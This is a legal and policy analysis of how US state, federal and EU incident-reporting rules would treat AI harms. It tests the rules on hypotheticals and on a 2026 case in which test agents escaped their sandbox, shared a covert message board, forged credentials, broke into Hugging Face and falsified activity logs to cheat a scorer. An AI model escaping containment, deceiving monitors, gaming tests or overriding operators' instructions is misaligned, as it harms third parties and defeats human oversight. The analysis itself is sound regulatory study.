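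SB 53 has no general category of reportable incident for near misses. For example, if a configuration mistake left a model's weights on a public server for a weekend, but nobody found them and nobody was hurt, California would not require an incident report.

The Moran bill would probably require a report. Its near-miss item applies when an incident or harm was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was avoided "only because of circumstances unrelated to" the developer's safeguards. These circumstances include a third party's conduct, a user's lack of capability or intent, "or other fortuity". If a model gives complete instructions for making a pathogen to a bored student who has no laboratory, only the student's circumstances prevent the harm. The developer might have to report this case anyway under the item on weapons, since the model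 has the capability. The items on evasion and weights also cover many failed attempts. The near-miss item therefore adds most when nobody attempted anything, as with the weights on the public server.

It leaves out near misses that a safeguard stopped. This limits the number of reports, since filters block dangerous requests all the time and a developer shouldn't have to report each one. But it also leaves out a case in which four safeguards fail and the fifth works. The October guidance is broader, covering any event that fell short of a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one". Almost any agent with too much access might fit that description. That breadth does little harm in voluntary guidance, but a duty with daily penalties would need a narrower trigger, such as the failure of all but one of the safeguards.

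Companies also have less reason to be frank about a near miss than about an accident, since there may be no damage to explain or victim who could complain. Hoefer warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. The Moran bill would address this by keeping reports out of evidence in civil, criminal and administrative proceedings against the developer that filed them. Governments could not use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. They could still act on the information to prevent a danger.

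This protection has limits. Anyone can still establish liability from information obtained independently, and the bill protects supporting material only if someone created it for "the sole purpose" of the report. A memo that engineers wrote to fix the fault would probably not qualify, even if the developer later attached it to the report.

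## Serious harm: thresholds, causation and what is left out

The state laws mostly ignore near misses. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm. This requirement keeps the number of reports down, and an injury is easier to establish than evasion of control.

A report triggered by harm comes after the damage, and whether one is required depends partly on luck. Suppose AI agents driving forklifts in two warehouses ignore the same stop command for eight seconds. One forklift breaks a worker's foot, and the other crushes a pallet of goods. Officials could learn the same thing about the model from either event, but California requires a report only of the broken foot.

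### How high the thresholds are

| Trigger | Harm to people | Harm to property | Causal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (state laws) | One death or bodily injury | Does not count | "causing" |
| Tampering with or theft of weights (state laws) | One death or bodily injury | Does not count | "results in" |
| Catastrophic risk (state laws) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | "materially contribute", "arising from a single incident" |
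| Critical harm (RAISE Act as first passed) | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion, including "rights in money" | "caused or materially enabled" |
| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | One death or serious harm to health | "Serious" harm, with no figure | "directly or indirectly" |

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use California's numbers and causal words. (New York's text does not contain the extra condition on evasion that Wiley Rein's summary described, so the definitions of catastrophic risk do match.)

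These thresholds cover minor injuries but can exclude large property losses. If an agent locks out its operators and burns down an empty $900 million data centre, the loss-of-control item does not apply because it excludes property damage, and the loss is too small for the catastrophic-risk item. The developer would have to report the incident if a security guard sprained a wrist while running from the fire.

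The gap also affects deliberate attacks. Suppose a man uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent and kills twelve people in a cinema. He controlled the model throughout and neither stole nor altered its weights, so the attack is reportable only as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties. A court might decide that the risk materialised when he released the gas, even though it killed fewer people than it could have. Arnold and Llerena seem to read the item as requiring more than 50 actual casualties, and a developer's lawyers probably would too. On that reading, California does not require a report of the attack.

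New York's first version set a higher threshold for casualties than California's. Gluck describes California's as higher, but an incident with 60 deaths would meet California's threshold and not New York's original one. New York's first version was broader for financial losses. The New York State Senate included damage to "rights in money", which could cover an emptied bank account, and did not require the losses to come from a single incident.

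### Losses that do not count

The limit of $1 billion matters less than it seems to, because many of the losses that people associate with AI incidents may not count towards it:

- **Stolen data.** California's definition of property, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes intangible property, so a secret formula may qualify. But someone who copies a file leaves the owner with the original, and a developer could argue that the owner has not lost it. The owner could reply that a secret formula is worth much less once a competitor has read it.
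- **Intrusion without damage.** An agent might spend a month inside an electricity company's network and leave everything running. A cyberattack is on the law's list of conduct, but here there is no obvious harm to count. The company may pay investigators $20 million, and it is doubtful whether that is damage to property.
- **Lost business.** If an agent closes a port for two weeks, traders may lose $1.5 billion in income although every crane still works. Courts often distinguish lost income from damage to property.
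- **Lost share value.** California and New York both exclude it. Without this exclusion, a company worth $500 billion would pass the threshold if nervous investors marked its shares down by slightly more than 0.2 per cent.
- **Harm to which the model did not materially contribute.** An agent may read a gas sensor correctly and pass the reading to an old program, which then opens the wrong valve because of its own fault. The exclusion for harm in combination with other software covers this case.

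The exclusion for share value could also leave most of the losses from a real disaster uncounted. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) cites the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and the market lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. If frontier models caused another such crash, hardly any of the fall in share prices would count towards California's $1 billion threshold.

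In AGORA's copy of California's law on incident reports, the exclusion for share value applies to the whole chapter. The exclusions for other software and for lawful federal government activity apply only to catastrophic risk. A lawful military strike that killed 60 people with a model's help would therefore not fall under catastrophic risk.

### The European "serious incident"

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm and sets much lower thresholds. Under Article 3, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

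- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of how critical infrastructure runs;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The item on fundamental rights has no equivalent in the state laws. A hiring system that rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin may cause a serious incident without injuring anyone or damaging anything. But this item lacks some of the advantage of a harm element, because people can't observe a breach of discrimination law as they can a broken foot. The company has to reach a legal conclusion about its own product before it knows whether to report.

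The word "irreversible" fits infrastructure poorly, because engineers nearly always restore the power eventually. A literal reading could therefore exclude a three-day blackout, although the blackout would still qualify if someone died as a result.

The term "serious incident" appears in two reporting duties. The first applies to high-risk systems, which are roughly AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and running critical infrastructure. The second applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Loss of control is one such risk.

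| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider |
| Report goes to | National market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate period | 5 days |
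| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | Usually 15 days | 15 days |
| Duty applies from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 |

For general-purpose models, Article 55 requires only a report "without undue delay", and the voluntary Code of Practice sets the number of days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these periods and adds that the provider must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

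The five-day period covers cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights, which are not on the Act's own list of harms. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report stolen weights until the theft leads to a listed harm. The rule for signatories is much stricter than California's item on weights.

The European Commission published draft guidance on the reporting duty for high-risk systems, along with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* describes early detection of risks as one aim of the duty. Because the duty begins only once harm has occurred, it can serve that aim only for people who might be harmed later.

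In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. The new dates are December 2027 for the list of sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). In August 2026, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the incident guidance as a draft on its web page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The draft covers what counts as a serious incident, how to assess causation and when a provider becomes aware of an incident. The template for general-purpose models is a separate document.

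### What the causal words require

"Causing" and "results in" normally require at least that the harm would not have happened without the alleged cause, which lawyers call but-for causation. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to a drug dealer whose customer died after taking several drugs. Experts could not say that the man would have lived without the dealer's heroin, so the prosecution had not shown that his death resulted from it. Burrage was a criminal case under a federal statute. A California court might read causation more broadly in a reporting law, but it would probably start from the same ordinary meaning.

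"Materially contribute" is easier to satisfy. Suppose terrorists would probably have made a pathogen without a model, but its help saved them four months and made the pathogen easier to spread. Nobody can say that the attack depended on the model, but the model plainly contributed to it. The statutes do not specify how large a contribution must be to count as material. The RAISE Act's earlier phrase, "materially enabled", arguably required more, since a person can contribute to an attack without making it possible.

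The European wording is the widest and covers harm that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. A surgical robot leads directly to a death if it cuts an artery and the patient dies. Hospital triage software leads to a death indirectly if it ranks a patient as non-urgent, a nurse follows the ranking and the patient dies. The wording would also cover an AI system that repeatedly gave engineers the wrong load for a stadium roof, which falls outside California's list of conduct.

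Taken literally, though, "indirectly" has no limit. If an airline's chatbot gives a passenger the wrong gate, she might miss her flight, drive instead, and be killed by a lorry on the motorway. The error led to her death in a sense, but nobody would learn much from a report about it. Officials will need some way to judge whether an error made the harm more likely. This one did so only in the trivial sense that driving is more dangerous than flying.

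The laws also differ on how sure a company must be before it has to report an incident. In the EU, a provider of a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. New York and Illinois use a similar standard of reasonable belief. In California, however, a developer that is still investigating the cause can say that it has not yet "discovered" an incident.

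New York's final law also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. It drops the first version's detailed test for harm that another person inflicts, leaving "materially contribute" as the test for those cases.

### Three warehouses and one billion dollars

Suppose medicine wholesalers in Fresno, Reno and Boise each use an AI agent to run a refrigerated warehouse. All three agents run on the same frontier model and share advice on saving electricity. On Monday the Fresno agent finds a way around a lock that staff put on the thermostat. It lets the warehouse warm up overnight and sends the method to the other two agents. The Reno agent copies it on Tuesday and the Boise agent on Thursday. Each firm loses $400 million of vaccines and other medicines, and nobody falls ill.

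The agents arguably evaded their users' control, which is on California's list of conduct. The losses come to:

3 × $400 million = $1.2 billion

Together, the three losses are above the threshold only if they all arise from "a single incident", a term the law does not define. The developer could point out that the losses involved three buildings, three owners and three nights. The Attorney General could answer that one trick spread from one agent to the others.

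Insurance lawyers face the same problem because many policies limit the payment for each "occurrence". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether two aircraft hitting two towers were one occurrence or two. The outcome differed between insurers after jury trials. Those that had agreed to a form treating a series of similar causes as one occurrence had to pay for one, and several of the others had to pay for two. Drafters of AI laws could avoid much of this kind of dispute by defining in one sentence what counts as a single event.

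Without one, the best test is probably whether one loss helped to cause the next. The warehouses would then be a single incident, because the Reno and Boise agents acted on the Fresno agent's message. A shared origin should not be enough, because then all the damage that one flaw ever caused, in any country and any year, would be a single incident. If the same flaw in the model had led each agent to the same trick without any communication between them, there would be three incidents.

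Even on the broader reading, the report comes too late. By Wednesday morning, losses have reached $800 million and the developer has nothing to report. Its 15-day reporting period starts on Thursday night at the earliest, when the medicines in Boise are already warm. An official who had heard about Fresno on Tuesday morning could have warned the Boise firm.

The answer would also change if each agent ran on a different developer's model. The Fresno model would have contributed to all $1.2 billion of damage, because its method spread, but the Boise model only to the loss in Boise. The Fresno model's developer might then be the only one with a duty to report, even though it may not know about the other warehouses.

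The first version of the RAISE Act would have avoided the argument about a single incident if the agents' conduct resembled a crime, as the Act separately required. But under its wording, an official could also have added up a million losses of $1,000 spread over ten years.

Under the European rules, $400 million of ruined medicine is presumably serious harm to property by itself, so nobody needs to add up the losses. The rules are harder to apply when several systems each do little harm alone. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the draft guidance for concentrating on one system and one occurrence. Their example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose, without any explicit coordination. No provider could find the serious incident by looking only at its own system.

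### A patient who waits for an ambulance

A county uses an agent to maintain the computers that route its emergency calls. Staff have told the agent never to touch the live system. The agent disables the live system to install an update, and calls fail for 40 minutes. A woman has a heart attack during that time, her husband cannot get through, and she dies before an ambulance arrives.

In the ordinary sense of the words, the county lost control of the agent, so in California the case depends on whether this loss of control caused her death. Suppose a cardiologist estimates that the delay cut her chance of survival from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. Of 100 patients like her, 90 would die with the delay, and 30 of those 90 would have lived without it. Given that she died, the probability that the delay made the difference is:

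(40 − 10) / 90 = 1/3

On a strict but-for test, the loss of control probably did not cause her death. The developer might still have to report the case if the delay further damaged her heart before she died, because bodily injury is enough. However, a court might regard that damage as part of her illness.

Now suppose that four such patients died during the outage, each with the same one-in-three probability, and that their cases are independent. The probability that the outage killed at least one of them is:

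1 − (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.80

The loss of control therefore quite likely killed someone, although nobody can name a particular patient whom it probably killed. The state laws require a death but don't require the developer to identify the victim. In New York and Illinois, these facts would probably support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, but a California developer could try to argue that it had not "discovered" one.

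Both results depend on the agent's instructions. If the county had allowed the agent to take the live system down for updates, nobody would have lost control of the agent in the usual sense, and California might not require a report of any of the deaths. The county's failure to have a backup telephone line matters less. In negligence cases, a second party's foreseeable carelessness does not usually stop the first party's conduct from counting as a cause, and the same reasoning fits a reporting duty. In New York, the developer could at least raise the county's failure as an argument.

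The answer is simpler in Europe for the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Code's ten-day period covers a death where there is "reasonable suspicion of causality", and a one-in-three probability is surely enough for suspicion. The incident would be covered even without the item on critical infrastructure, which might not apply anyway because the county restored the system after 40 minutes.

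### Noise, and news that everyone has heard

The best argument for a high threshold is that it spares officials the many minor reports a broad definition would produce. It is also fair to developers, because they could not plausibly claim to be unaware that an event with more than 50 casualties was serious.

Arnold and Llerena reply that the government and the public would learn nothing new from a law that required reports only of massive damage or loss of life. They also object that existing laws make reporting depend on whether an event shows increased risk, which a developer often cannot tell until someone has investigated it. The purpose of the report is to start that investigation. Since a report requires little more than a date, a reason and a short description, they see no need for such a demanding threshold. They would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures and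 make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody has suffered harm.

Their objection is strong but somewhat overstated. Everyone would know about an outbreak that killed 60 people, but they might not know that a model had helped to make the pathogen, and the developer might be the only one with logs showing it. A single death after a failed emergency call may never reach the news, or may be reported as a computer fault. California's threshold of one injury for loss of control can therefore give officials information they would otherwise lack. The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion does so much less often, and it excludes cases such as the cinema attack and the data centre fire, from which officials could learn just as much.

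The objection that reports would create noise is also weaker when reports are short and few companies have to file them. Reading that an agent burned down an empty building takes less time than deciding whether the building was worth $1 billion.

New York has some room to change this without a new law. Its office may consider additional reporting requirements if it finds they would help safety and transparency, so it could ask about large losses below the threshold. A developer might challenge such a rule in court by arguing that the legislature chose its thresholds deliberately.

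## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion tested against each definition

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far less harm than most items in the state laws require. OpenAI nevertheless calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. A reporting law should cover such an event unless there is a good reason to exclude it.

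### What the agents did

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, since they would have hidden what the models could do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions told each agent to use only one specified vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research over six days at OpenAI's offices.

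Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified vulnerability did not provide a way in. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, 93 per cent came from those 198. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them set up a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Agents reached the internet through flaws in a server that supplied their software, then got into Hugging Face with login details they found online. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

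Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. The agents were trying to cheat on a test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked, whereas OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions.

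| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken over the software server, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
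| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI points to an ExploitGym run |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the run to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. On 19 July, suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network, which agents had also attacked, triggered an alert at OpenAI. Its staff connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, when they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some earlier signs could have led it to respond sooner.

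### Three Californian items that fail for lack of harm

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, assessed the intrusion under California's SB 53 in July, before either OpenAI or METR had published a full account. They concluded that three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident did not apply because they require harm that had not occurred. The later OpenAI and METR reports do not change this conclusion.

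Nobody was hurt, so neither the item on model weights nor the item on loss of control applies. The item on model weights would not have applied even if the agents had copied a model out. OpenAI had lost control of the agents in the ordinary sense, since they spent at least eleven days outside the limits it had set for them. But without an injury, a court would not need to decide what "loss of control" means in the law.

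The item on catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the intrusion in one respect. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the law lists both kinds of conduct. But the intrusion did not cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state could argue, as with the cinema attack, that the risk materialised anyway, but that argument is weaker here because the state would have to explain how agents looking for clues about a test might have done $1 billion of damage.

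### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

That leaves the item on deception, which requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena thought the event might meet each condition individually but doubted that it met all of them, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task.

METR later found that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. The agents believed that the scoring software would read these records and reject any answer reached by the wrong route, so they built a tool that made the records show a different command from the one they had run. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 records it examined. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the examples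 METR found were small tests like this, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

This is strong evidence that the agents used "deceptive techniques", because the tool's only use was to give a false account to any person or system that read the record. A test based on intention is also unusually easy to apply here, because the agents openly discussed how to fool the scorer in their written reasoning.

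It is less clear that the agents used these techniques against OpenAI to subvert its "controls or monitoring". In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. That should not matter much by itself, since a company that runs tens of thousands of agents has to check them mostly with software. As with the error hidden in a coding test, it is uncertain whether a scorer counts as a control, but OpenAI uses such scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. In this test, though, a false pass would have made the model look better at hacking than it was, which might have led OpenAI to adopt stronger safeguards than necessary.

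The agents were trying to beat a check that did not exist, because OpenAI had never set up the scorer to read the records. The agents' mistake makes no difference if the law covers techniques whose purpose is to subvert monitoring, as its wording suggests. But if the deception has to succeed, it is hard to argue that they subverted any monitoring, because the scorer was not checking the records.

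The two reports also seem to conflict on what the agents achieved. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. METR says agents altered outputs in the transcripts its investigators were reading. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors rely on a record separate from those transcripts, and a regulator would want to know whether they do.

A forged credential may be better evidence of deception than the false entries. On 26 June, an agent presented one to OpenAI's software server, which granted it administrator access. Counting this as deception would make much ordinary hacking deception too, because intruders often pretend to be someone with permission. A court might therefore prefer to keep the phrase for attempts to mislead the people and systems that watch a model. However, the statute refers to "controls or monitoring", and a system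 that checks credentials is plainly a control.

### Whether the test was exempt

SB 53's deception item does not apply to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported in July that the law expressly excluded the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagreed, because the test was designed to elicit hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment, not deception of the developer or an attack on a real company.

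Arnold and Llerena's reading is better. The exception covers tests designed to bring out "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. The agents' instructions were to use a single vulnerability in a single target. OpenAI has also said the models' actions were unintended, which would make it awkward to argue that it designed the test to produce them.

The company would probably find the forged credential easiest to defend. A test that switches off safety filters to measure how well a model hacks is presumably designed to bring out techniques such as forgery, so the exception might cover the forgery even though the agent used it on the wrong target. The argument is weaker for the false records, because the purpose of a hacking test is not to learn whether the agent will lie about its results.

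### Whether the deception showed greater catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena considered the risk condition the hardest to meet. They accepted that an AI system that can hack on its own could do more damage, but thought this event was a long way from one that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion of property.

The August reports provide more evidence of risk. They describe hundreds of agents that divided up work, shared stolen credentials and took over parts of another company's infrastructure within a day. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the event "a major warning shot". OpenAI itself calls it a "critical shift in the security landscape". It would be strange for a developer to say that publicly and then tell the state that nothing had shown a material increase in risk.

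But the model has to use its deceptive techniques "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so the evidence of risk has to come from the deception. The most alarming fact is that about 700 agents attacked another company, while the clearest deception consists of small tests of a tool for falsifying records. A lawyer for the developer would insist that the two be considered separately. The forged credential connects them somewhat better, because agents that can get administrator access by deception can then take much larger actions.

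Important evidence is also missing because the investigators, by agreement with OpenAI, did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Knowing this would help a good deal in assessing catastrophic risk. Without it, a developer could reasonably decide either way on whether the event meets the deception item's condition about catastrophic risk. The event probably, or at least arguably, meets the item's other conditions.

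If the forged credential was reportable, OpenAI arguably discovered the incident on 5 July, when it found that its server had been taken over. California's 15-day reporting deadline would then have fallen on 20 July, a week after the agents lost access to Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline, had that law been in force, would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the break-in began.

### What the emergency office said

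At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether the state's Office of Emergency Services had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. Jonathan Snow, the office's deputy director for homeland security, replied that it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

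Snow did not say which condition was missing. Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them, including 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Earlier in the hearing she had applied those figures to loss of control, but in the statute they apply to catastrophic risk, and a loss of control needs only one injury. Neither she nor Snow mentioned the deception item in this exchange, so his answer shows what the office had concluded but not how it interprets the one item that might have applied. He also answered 16 days before the METR and OpenAI reports came out.

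OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to classify the event until the company had finished its investigation. He said that loss of control had technical and legal meanings and that OpenAI considered several factors, including whether a model was directed towards the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain its actions. Neither of these factors appears in SB 53. Both could favour the company, because the agents were trying to pass the test they had been given and people eventually contained them. The first factor became harder to rely on after 26 August, when OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

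Snow pointed out that the state knew about the incidents only because companies had chosen to disclose them. Bauer-Kahan thought this voluntary information was probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced. She was probably right, since the law asks for so little detail and OpenAI later published a long technical report. But a company that discloses voluntarily also decides what outsiders may examine. OpenAI chose the period METR investigated, which excluded the activity in May, and the investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it was still unclear what OpenAI had known and when.

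### The same facts under the other definitions

| Definition | Does it cover the event? | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (same wording in New York and Illinois) | Uncertain, though California's emergency office said no | Whether the deception showed greater catastrophic risk |
| S. 2938, "loss-of-control scenario" | Yes | The agents broke their instructions, and no harm is necessary |
| Moran bill (AI Incident Reporting Act) | Probably | The agents tried to gain unauthorised access |
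| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Probably | Whether the incident increased the risk of critical harm |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Probably | Loss of control is undefined but needs no harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | Too little harm, and the event began in a structured test |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Doubtful | No harm on the Act's list clearly occurred |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed it | Probably, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol | A serious cybersecurity breach is enough |
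| Apollo Research's three degrees | A deviation, the lowest degree | Damage apparently far below $1.4 billion |

The event meets the definition in the Senate bill, S. 2938, in several ways. The agents used methods that their instructions prohibited, broke the rules that kept them apart, and operated far outside their intended scope. Many joined the attack after other agents asked them to or assigned them work, and METR notes that they may have taken these messages as instructions. Their behaviour would still meet the definition, because the bill counts only instructions from human designers or operators. However, the bill would not have required OpenAI to report anything, because it uses the definition to organise government testing.

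The Moran bill would have required a report, unless its exception for evaluations applied. The exception covers only models that are not in production, so it could not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. For the internal model, OpenAI could argue that the behaviour did not indicate what would happen in deployment. In its follow-up experiments, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Even after such a drop, a rate that started high may still matter across millions of sessions. The exception also requires that only the evaluation brought out the behaviour, but agents had already attacked the software server during ordinary training in May.

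If the Moran bill had been law, its seven-day reporting period could have started around 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent getting onto the internet against the rules. A report would then have been due in early June, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board. The bill's deadline depends on what the developer knows or believes, so the start date would depend on whether a few engineers' knowledge counts as the company's.

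The July draft of the AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have covered the breach, even though the bill's sponsors cited it as a reason to support the bill. A court could decide that the exclusion for structured testing ended when the agents left the sandbox, but the breach would still fall short of the bill's threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

In Europe, the answer depends on whether the provider has signed the Code of Practice. Under the AI Act's own list of harms, Hugging Face might claim serious harm to its property, and any exposure of personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights. The event fits better under the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting period. However, the Act's duties generally concern models that a provider places on the European market. Only about 5 per cent of the agents ran on a model that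 OpenAI had released, so OpenAI might argue that most of the event fell outside the rules.

Apollo Research's scale gives the event its lowest grade because it measures both severity and persistence in dollars. The event was fairly persistent in ways that an estimate of the damage would not capture. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access at OpenAI. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI reported shutting down the related internal models on 23 July, then found and shut down another version on 29 July.

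### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because the bill could have been triggered in several ways.

Two of the bill's four kinds of safety incident fit the facts well. The agents acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, and the controls meant to isolate them failed critically. Neither kind of incident requires deception or an injury, so the bill would have avoided most of the difficulties with SB 53.

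However, every trigger requires an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. An opponent could argue that this one didn't, because the agents were trying to get a better test score and not to destroy anything.

Wiener still has the stronger argument. The bill's test is the risk that the incident created, and these agents had left the sandbox. For part of the weekend of 11 and 12 July, unsupervised software had administrator-level access to systems at a company that many AI developers rely on. This raised the chance of a very costly accident, whatever the agents were looking for. It is less certain that anyone could have demonstrated an increased risk of harm on the scale the bill required. SB 1047 would therefore probably have covered the incident, and Wiener's claim is reasonable as a statement of belief.

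It is unclear whether the bill would have prevented the intrusion. According to Legiplex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, the bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. Calvin argued that these audits, along with a duty to take additional measures, could have started to address such incidents. An auditor might have questioned why so many tests shared one software server and one set of credentials. But the audit would have checked the company's compliance with the bill, and the agents used previously unknown flaws in the server.

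### The Anthropic and Meta incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and discovered that its models had hacked three companies. This case differs from OpenAI's in ways that change whether some of the definitions apply.

Anthropic's models did not break out of anything. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats policy at the company, told the August hearing that the prompt had wrongly said there was no internet access. The organisations the models entered had names very similar to those of the imaginary targets in the test. On this account, the models did not deceive the developer, so their conduct does not meet the first condition of SB 53's deception item. Guru also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. SB 53 would therefore not cover what that model did, even if someone had died.

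Under the Moran bill, the models in these cases made an "attempt" to gain unauthorised access if the word depends on effect, because the real organisations had not given permission. If it depends on intention, they may not have, because Guru said they believed they were still inside the exercise. She also said that the model had realised it had internet access, which makes it harder to know what it "believed". OpenAI's agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, so they made an attempt on either reading.

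Snow mentioned a similar incident at Meta. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

### What California did next

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). When that report appeared on 24 August, there was very little time for a new proposal because the legislative session ended on 31 August (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*).

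Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him by the end of September. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* lists AI transparency and AI auditing among the subjects, but not incident reporting. It is unclear whether anyone introduced a bill to change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the existing law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and the limit is sensible, since the state's AI safety officials don't need a special report when criminals steal an AI company's payroll records. But in July the company's own models broke into another business. An amendment could make that kind of intrusion reportable without covering ordinary thefts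 from AI companies. At the hearing in August, Snow had been more open to change, saying that the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if the thresholds needed to change.

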